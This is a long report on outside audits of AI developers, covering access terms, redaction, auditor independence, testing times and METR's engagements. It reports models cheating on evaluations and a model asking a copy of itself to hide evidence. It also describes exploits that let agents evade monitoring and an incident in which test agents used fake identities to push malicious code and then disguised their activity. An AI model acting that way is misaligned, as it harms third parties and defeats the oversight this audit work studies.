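# Outside audits and site visits at AI developers: access terms, independence and credibility

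## What outside auditors and visitors do, and what a developer can control

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot, that train advanced AI models. In an outside audit, a person or organization outside the developer examines its models or practices and reports a conclusion. In recent years, several developers have let outsiders test models before release, read internal records or work for a time in their offices. Developers grant most of this access voluntarily and usually set the terms.

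One argument for bringing in outsiders is that developers have a conflict of interest. A developer decides whether its own model is safe enough to sell while competing with other companies to sell first, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders bring other expertise and some protection against groupthink. It cites tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. It also argues that more openness alone would not be enough, because many of the details that matter are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Outside evaluation also has a commercial purpose, since a hospital or ministry choosing a model can hardly investigate the company that made it. NAAIMES (2026), an international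 network of government bodies that work on measuring AI, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption.

The word "audit" has no fixed meaning. Bogen says in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that her team reviewed, by her estimate, hundreds of assessments. They found people using "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for different activities. She worries that a legislature could require an audit and get a box-ticking exercise. It is safer to go by what the outsiders do than by what the work is called.

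### What each kind of examination yields

A test before release measures one model, but its conclusions can depend on the tester's judgement and on the developer's own evidence. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that studies what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, a view of the model's reasoning, and written answers to some of METR's questions. METR set the model software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating: about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based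 partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

The reviewer of a developer's risk report starts with the developer's written argument that a danger is low and checks whether the evidence supports it. METR published two such reviews for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, one of a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 and one of a section on the risks of automated research. A good reviewer will catch a bad inference, but it is much harder to notice that a relevant document is missing.

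In an incident investigation, outsiders trace the causes of something that has gone wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for example, examines how OpenAI's AI agents came to hack the platform Hugging Face. Investigators produce an account of one chain of events, which may not be typical of the company.

Embedded evaluation means that outsiders work inside the developer for weeks or months. They can trace a question through the company's records and ask the people who made the decision about it, so they learn how the company runs as well as how a model behaves. METR lists a small exercise of roughly this type from March 2026, in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An assessment can also cover several developers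 at once. Four developers took part in the study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents they use internally, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that METR had access to the most capable internal models of all four.

A visit is the loosest arrangement. Writers, officials or researchers come for a few hours or days, meet staff, perhaps watch a demonstration, and write up what they saw and heard. A guided visit is one where the company arranges or approves the itinerary, hosts and exhibits. Visitors come away with descriptions and impressions, and sometimes with better questions.

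### Access, attestation and redaction

Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the values it computes as it runs. Brundage and colleagues call anything in between "gray-box" access. This can include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that developers often hide from ordinary users. An auditor who can read it may find a plan to cheat that the answer doesn't reveal.

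In *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, Cen and Alur recommend black-box access as the minimum. It exposes few company secrets, works on any kind of model, and lets an auditor try inputs that no user has yet thought of. They concede that it can be inefficient or even ineffective on its own.

An auditor cannot learn from querying a model whether the company is running a second version internally with fewer safeguards. For such facts, the auditor may have to accept an attestation, the developer's formal statement that something is true. An attestation is useful because it puts the company's claim on record, and someone may later hold the company to it. But a reader who relies on it is trusting the developer, even if the auditor has signed other parts of the report.

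Redaction is the removal of information from a report before publication at the developer's request, usually to protect trade secrets. Auditors sometimes also choose to withhold information. For example, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological dangers, leaves out details that could be hazardous. A redaction statement is the auditor's published note on whether anything removed mattered to the conclusions.

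### Six points of control

A developer can control who comes, which questions are in scope, which evidence it supplies, which staff may speak, how long the work lasts, and what the auditor publishes. An invented case shows why each of these matters. Larkspur, a developer, is about to release a model and claims that the model cannot break into a well-defended company network. An auditor, who is honest and competent throughout this example, tests the model and reports, "We found no evidence that the model can do this."

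Suppose first that Larkspur chose this auditor from five candidates, after reading what each had written about its rivals. The sentence in the report is still true, but it comes from the candidate Larkspur liked best, and the reader doesn't know what the other four would have found. Brundage and colleagues observe that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They want standard contracts partly to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

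An audit's scope can mislead readers without anybody intending it. The contract covers the model that Larkspur will sell, but Larkspur's engineers use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The audit supports a conclusion about the product but not about the internal version, though a hurried reader will come away thinking that Larkspur is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this portfolio blindness, in which auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

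A developer can also control what evidence the auditor sees. If Larkspur supplies the model only with its safety filters switched on, the auditor may have measured the filters, which a thief who stole the weights would not have to deal with. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety training for similar reasons, and discloses which versions it had for each test. If Larkspur hands over 200 logs from its own break-in trials, all of failed attempts, the reader needs to know who picked them and out of how many.

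Larkspur also has a written rule that a security team must approve every release. The auditor reads the rule and interviews the head of safety, who describes it accurately. An engineer skipped the approval last month but was not on the interview list. The reader can therefore conclude that the rule exists, but not that people follow it.

"We found no evidence" means little after three days of testing and considerably more after three months. Some of a model's abilities appear only after a skilled tester has worked out how to elicit them, so a short test may miss them. The timing of the audit also matters. If an auditor finishes the night before launch, the company has no time to act on the findings before release, and if Larkspur loosens a filter a week later, the report no longer describes the system in use.

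The last step is publication. The auditor's draft had a second sentence: "With one added tool, the model succeeded in two of forty attempts." Larkspur must leave that sentence in if it may remove only trade secrets, but can delete it if it has editorial control, meaning power to approve or change the text beyond removing confidential facts. The public would then see the same reassuring report as if the two successes had never happened. A redaction statement gives some protection, provided that the auditor is free to write one the developer dislikes. SecureBio goes further and does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings.

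Generous access at one stage of an audit does not make up for a developer's control over another stage. If Larkspur can stop the report, an auditor could spend three months inside the company with access to every log and still be unable to tell the public anything.

### Three senses of independence

Developers and auditors both call this work "independent", which can mean at least three things: the auditor does not depend on the developer's money, chooses the methods, or decides what to publish. An auditor can be independent in any one of these ways but not the others.

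METR used its own tasks and scoring to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and it takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication. METR reports an informal understanding that they were checking for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. SecureBio, by contrast, asks some for-profit companies to cover the costs of an assessment, never on terms that depend on the result, and keeps control of the analysis and write-up in its public reports. Which of the two is more independent depends on whether independence refers to funding or to control over publication.

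Cen and Alur sort auditors into internal, external and independent, and distinguish the last two by whether the auditor has a financial tie to the organisation under audit. But an auditor who takes no fee may still need the developer's goodwill to get future access. METR has acknowledged that such considerations affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Access also limits an auditor's choice of methods. An auditor with black-box access can use only methods that consist of sending inputs and reading outputs.

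Bogen points out that people with no relationship to a company have the most freedom to criticise it but often lack the access to check the details. METR, for example, has tested models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. The developers could not choose its methods or delay its report, but they also did not show it internal records.

### Why a visit is weaker evidence than an audit

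A hypothetical journalist visits Larkspur in the same month. She is sceptical and well prepared, her hosts believe in their safety work, and nobody lies. She watches the model refuse to attack a network, talks to four researchers who are frank about what worries them, and writes that the company takes the danger seriously. She may be entirely right about those four researchers, but they may not represent the whole company.

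The weak step is inferring what the company does from what the journalist saw. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a part as enough to judge the whole. They are writing about auditors, who can easily drift, often unintentionally, towards what is easiest to examine instead of what matters most for risk. A visitor can make the same error and has fewer ways to correct it. An auditor with the right access can draw logs at random, decide beforehand what result would count as failure, run the test hundreds of times and record the method so that a second auditor can repeat it. The journalist saw one demonstration, and if the model had failed at it in rehearsal, her hosts would probably have shown her something else. That wouldn't be dishonest, since people who are proud of their work show the parts that work.

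The hosts' sincerity does not help much, because it bears only on whether they believe what they say. Four candid researchers can provide decent evidence about their team's mood but little about the internal version with fewer safeguards, which none of them mentioned because none works on it.

Visits are still useful. Interviews are part of any serious audit, and a perceptive visitor may notice that two managers give different answers about who can halt a release, but someone with access to the decision records still has to find out which manager was right.

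### Four positions on the terms

Few people in this debate want to keep outsiders out altogether, so most of the argument is about terms. Some think developers should control access and review reports before publication, because the secrets at stake are theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a similar practice, in which member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate". Others want auditors to work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. METR has called for something close to this after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those most troubled by the commercial tie want auditors whom developers neither choose nor pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent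 Assessments of General Purpose AI* addresses payment by proposing a common fund to which developers would contribute. Still others think the law should set both access and independence. One reader argued for this, for incidents above a fixed severity, in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* at the online forum LessWrong.

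## The terms auditors have worked under

All sides in this debate cite the same few engagements. METR carried out many of the well-documented ones, and its reports often describe the conditions. METR, then called ARC Evals, published results on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes such work as informal pilots, in which companies gave some non-public access and free computing credits but made no formal commitments. Testing times varied widely. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that outside groups had "a number of weeks" with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, while METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview that September.

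### Testing time before release

Most public figures on testing time come from single sentences in auditors' reports or in system cards, which developers publish alongside new models. The figures below up to April 2026 are from miclchen's collection. An AI model gathered them and miclchen spot-checked them, so individual entries could be wrong, but the collection quotes the source sentence for nearly every one. The last row is from METR (2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an API, an interface that lets software send inputs to a model.

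| Model and release | Auditor | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
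| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
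| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Access times did not grow steadily over these two years, and they are short by the standards of two policy documents that miclchen quotes. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard from the same year, says auditors often need at least that long for substantially new systems. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest to 20 business days. METR received a first version four weeks before release, worked on it for three weeks and gave OpenAI preliminary results six days before the launch. The British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended time.

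Developers disclose testing times for only some models, so the table may not show normal practice. An auditor who receives a model a week before launch may have less than a week to test it, and the version may differ from the one the public gets. The British institute, for example, had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some sources may only appear to disagree. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini would match if the system card counted working days.

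A short testing window can also leave an auditor unable to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on February 5, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Apollo expected the experiments it had in mind to take much longer to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card.

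### What government institutes have received

The two government institutes in the table work under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) says that the company was among the first to sign with both CAISI, the American institute, and AISI, the British one. By September 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating OpenAI's models for abilities relevant to national security, in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's work with the two institutes also included joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse.

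In July 2025 the American institute examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the team early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two vulnerabilities that it at first thought nobody could exploit. After further analysis, it found a way to combine them with another kind of attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A team with only three working days might well have stopped before doing that analysis.

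This account comes from the company, which chose the examples to show that the partnership works. It does show that a government body can get access before release and keep testing afterwards. But under a voluntary agreement, the institute cannot insist on access if a developer refuses, or on more time if it offers only a few days.

### Approval before publication

In 2025 and 2026 METR repeatedly had to show developers its text before publishing. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before it came out. OpenAI had also filled in an "assurance checklist" for that evaluation. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had redacted from the report: details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning,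 and some context about the interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers therefore could not see all of the wording that had reassured METR.

In a second review, in 2025, the developer also set the scope. OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, and wanted to know whether a malicious person could retrain it to be dangerous. It ran its own retraining experiments and asked outsiders, including METR, to criticise the method. METR received a draft paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests on an earlier model, and then met OpenAI's researchers. Under OpenAI's guidelines, recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, propose either better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities or additional tests, and be feasible within 14 business days with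 data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. METR counted five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented. In the sixth, METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as highly capable in a dangerous field, and it considered this request only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

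OpenAI also asked for one material change to METR's text, about this same recommendation. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with the earlier draft to show how the company had responded. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison. This was an ordinary confidentiality request, and METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but the removal left the public with less evidence on the only urgent point still open.

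### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, its chain of thought, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for outside assessors. OpenAI also provided written answers, which updated a questionnaire it had first filled in for METR's Frontier Risk Report a few months earlier.

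Information from OpenAI mattered more than usual because METR's own measurement gave no stable result. METR counted the model's cheating as failure, then as success, and also tried leaving out every attempt that involved cheating. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR therefore judged the model by the long-term trend in AI abilities and the scores that OpenAI had shared.

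METR also relied on OpenAI for reports of the model's misconduct inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But it warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. In METR's view, a test before release cannot settle whether that has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

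OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its evaluation, which METR considers a reasonable way to protect trade secrets. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. OpenAI had the legal right to block anything else, including conclusions about risk that relied on private scores or incident reports. METR did not have to test that right, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

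Three months later, Anthropic's terms for Claude Opus 5.5 were slightly different. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. Readers cannot tell which phrases came from Anthropic. METR examined only whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds or assess the model's alignment.

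### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated different terms for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) had set out the plan, which was to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at its release, and combine the results into a public report on the industry. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm, advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

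The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going. METR collected answers through a questionnaire, which OpenAI later updated for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report.

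None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR calls these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, and a comparison with its GPT-5 and gpt-oss reports supports that.

The companies still had two ways to keep information from the public. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had left. Readers therefore can't tell from the report whether a fifth company started and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR said in a published redaction statement that the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR alone judged which omissions were important, and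 it acknowledges that it removed some interesting supporting details without noting it.

METR made further concessions of its own. It set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question, as many careful authors would. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a customer or a legislator might want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best.

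### Two stays inside developers

In 2026 METR twice sent a researcher into a developer's offices to test the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Each stay lasted three weeks, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications. METR found weaknesses in the monitoring both times.

A member of Anthropic's staff proposed the METR researcher's stay at the company, and the stay was separate from the Frontier Risk Report. The researcher had access to internal systems and, according to METR's progress report, played the part of a misbehaving AI model. METR published a post about the stay on March 26 and later discussed some of the findings for the first time in the Frontier Risk Report, alongside information that Anthropic had supplied.

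The stay at OpenAI ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. The researchers could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. CNA reports that OpenAI had both of them escorted on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises". The same article says AI companies worry that on-site evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Escorts and company devices make that harder. They also let the developer see much of how the auditors work, though there is no sign that OpenAI used this to interfere.

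OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the stay ended. METR and Redwood had agreed in advance to publish nothing more detailed and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. According to CNA, they could not independently disclose the redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

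OpenAI had accepted other terms in the same summer. METR published a redaction statement for the Hugging Face investigation, in which three outsiders worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. In November, OpenAI signed four agreements with outside assessors, one of which lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

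The July stay also ended before anyone outside could check the repairs. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they told CNA they had not verified this. They had assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before July 21, while OpenAI was already expanding it. By October the system had changed from the one described in the summary, and the claim that it was now safer came from OpenAI.

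### The terms compared

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR raises its money elsewhere, and its *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The other terms vary much more than payment does, even between engagements with the same developer. A dash means that the short accounts by METR and CNA do not mention the term.

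| Engagement | Access | Duration | Payment | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | Model, its reasoning, answers to a checklist | Three weeks | None | After OpenAI's review | Sato listed the redactions afterwards |
| METR on the gpt-oss method, October 2025 | Draft paper, data description, transcripts, a meeting | – | – | Needed OpenAI's approval | One comparison with a confidential draft removed |
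| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models with raw chain of thought, non-public answers, at four companies | Four-week assessment period | – | No company approval, but companies could withdraw silently | Companies could redact their own information; METR published a statement |
| METR at Anthropic, early 2026 | Internal systems, from inside the company | Three weeks | – | METR published a post | – |
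| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, raw chain of thought, written answers | – | None | Needed OpenAI's approval | METR changed no conclusions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some staff, with escorts and company devices | Three weeks | – | Broad summary only | OpenAI could redact; auditors could not independently disclose it |
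| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Model through an API | 10 business days | None | Anthropic could edit; METR signed off | – |

Auditors with deeper access were not always freer to publish. The two researchers at OpenAI could read internal code, which METR could not do when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could tell the public less than METR could about what OpenAI had removed. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had fairly deep access and no company could veto the public text. This may be because the report covered four companies, so METR could anonymise a sensitive fact instead of dropping it.

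METR also limits what its own staff may say. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model METR is testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Another rule is "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info." Developers have good reason to want such rules before they give auditors access. But the rules also mean that an auditor who has seen a developer's internal records may have to stay silent during public disputes about that company, even if the developer has not asked for silence.

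## The case for developers controlling access and reviewing reports

Developers argue that they should decide who comes in, what those people see and which facts can be disclosed, because the developer bears much of the loss if something leaks. An outsider who works inside the company learns things that a rival would pay for or an attacker could use, and she still knows them after she leaves.

### Secrets, copies and rivals

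A developer's most valuable property is easy to steal because a model's weights are a file and an improvement in training may fit on one page. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the Forum's member companies, recommends giving auditors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting weights and training data. The Forum also expects auditors to show that they can keep sensitive material safe before they receive any. This requirement makes sense because an auditor with weak security gives thieves another way to get the material.

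A rival can also copy a model without access to its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. According to TechRider's *Accesul la viitoarele modele AI ale OpenAI*, which relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI investigated whether a group linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek took large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024, possibly to train its own models. This account is second-hand and describes a suspicion about a service open to customers, not about an audit. But auditors often get more access than customers do. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, which would probably be more useful for training a copy than the answers alone.

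Auditors' careers are another concern, because so few organisations can do this work that the same people may examine competing developers or go on to work for one. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes two precautions under discussion for embedded evaluations: company employees would watch the auditors work, and nobody could be embedded at two developers at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Such rules are reasonable for individuals, but if developers had applied them to whole organisations and to every kind of audit, METR could not have examined four companies in the same month for its Frontier Risk Report.

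### Details that help attackers

The public shares the developer's interest in keeping some findings quiet for a while. When the American institute attacked ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it found weaknesses that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and, as OpenAI acknowledged, impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. METR and Redwood's stay at OpenAI turned up an exploit that, according to CNA, agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Publishing working instructions for either attack before the flaws were fixed would have endangered people who had no part in the audit.

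Under OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give software makers similar time to fix flaws. But the reason for waiting disappears once the developer has fixed the flaw, so this argument supports a delay with an end date and gives little support to a permanent veto.

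### When a test does the damage

Developers can also cite a case where outside testing put strangers at risk. In July 2026 the British institute, AISI, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents practise attacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block misuse for hacking, and left internet access open so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would.

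Agents acted outside the test in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After a public challenge, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

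AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. It had no live monitoring built for the evaluation, so the activity went on for three days before general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour. It had not told the agents to leave real people and systems alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI also concedes that it was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

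OpenAI (2026) disclosed a second incident, with clearer damage, on August 4. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. A model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it.

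OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how to identify high-risk tests, agree on their scope, and judge requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and reporting incidents. The announcement gave no specific requirements for any of these. There had already been a six-day gap in reporting, as AISI detected its incident on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

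Both cases are good evidence for setting conditions on how auditors run dangerous tests. The same conditions should apply to developers, since OpenAI's own agents had recently hacked Hugging Face. The incidents are much weaker evidence for letting developers control what auditors publish. Other testers could learn from AISI's mistakes because AISI described them in a public report, which was unflattering to both AISI and the models' developers.

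### Fear of losing voluntary access

Another argument is that auditors who ask for too much could lose access. Most access is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can stop inviting auditors, and the public would then learn less than it does from a redacted report. METR and Redwood were concerned about this risk in their Hugging Face investigation. According to Reuters, they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

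Access can lapse. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. That is not evidence that demanding terms were the reason. Four developers stayed in METR's Frontier Risk Report without a veto over the public text. This suggests that developers will tolerate more than the argument assumes, although others may have withdrawn silently.

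The argument is somewhat circular when developers make it themselves, because they are predicting their own behaviour. Auditors still have a practical reason to compromise as long as access depends on developers' goodwill.

### What the published policies allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusually open about the terms for auditors. By default, they get models that are public or ready for release, and OpenAI gives deeper access when a test requires it. OpenAI offers to pay all auditors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Auditors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

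The policy also explains why OpenAI sometimes decides what form an audit takes. OpenAI limited outsiders to reviewing its gpt-oss experiments because few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure and expertise to run their own. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that developers' tests can be hard for outsiders to repeat because they may rely on proprietary techniques or on systems that a company cannot share securely.

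OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) has the best material on accuracy. Results can depend heavily on the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work) and on how much computing the auditor allows. When AISI raised the limit on one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of the successes were cheating.

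A developer's engineers will often be the first to notice that an auditor has set up a model badly, so letting them see a draft is sensible. But they can point out an error and supply the data to prove it without having the power to approve the text. In its playbook, OpenAI asks auditors to report the claim they tested, the system and its safeguards, the budget, the methods and the checks on validity. This is all "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI does not specify who judges whether a concern is serious enough.

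OpenAI's contracts go further than the argument from trade secrets requires. In an excerpt that OpenAI published with its policy, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the auditor creates by using them, so an auditor's own test results can be confidential to OpenAI. The results are no longer confidential on this ground once the model is released, but a version without safeguards may never be released, and the auditor still needs written approval to publish. Under another excerpt, trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain secret, and most other information for two years, by which time a finding about a model may be mostly of historical interest.

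The Forum's rule of minimum necessary information has a different weakness. Someone must decide what is necessary, and an auditor who has not seen a record will struggle to argue that it matters. The Forum lists selective use of supportive data as a common flaw in safety arguments. It also notes that documents show how a company intended a system to work, which may differ from how it runs. Both points are reasons to show auditors more than the developer thinks they need.

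### The October 2026 negotiations

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said auditors should be free from editorial control. Two people familiar with the talks that followed told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what auditors could publish. One Reuters source said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some auditors appeared to have moved on.

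Reuters also saw a contract with language that developers already use in certain agreements and that can bar an auditor from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry. How much this one restricts an auditor depends on what counts as confidential, and OpenAI's published excerpts show how broadly that can be defined.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said auditors it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that auditors can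 disclose whether it made major redactions.

The claims about October 5 and 8 come from unnamed people, and the October 8 claim comes from only one of them. But neither company's reply fully rebuts the story. Anthropic's reply doesn't rule out that the description fits some of its discussions, and its policy for new firms includes the disputed power. OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its recent practice. In June it insisted on approving METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nine days after the Reuters story, METR and Redwood published a summary with redactions that they could not independently disclose. OpenAI may have changed its position for new agreements, which would be an improvement.

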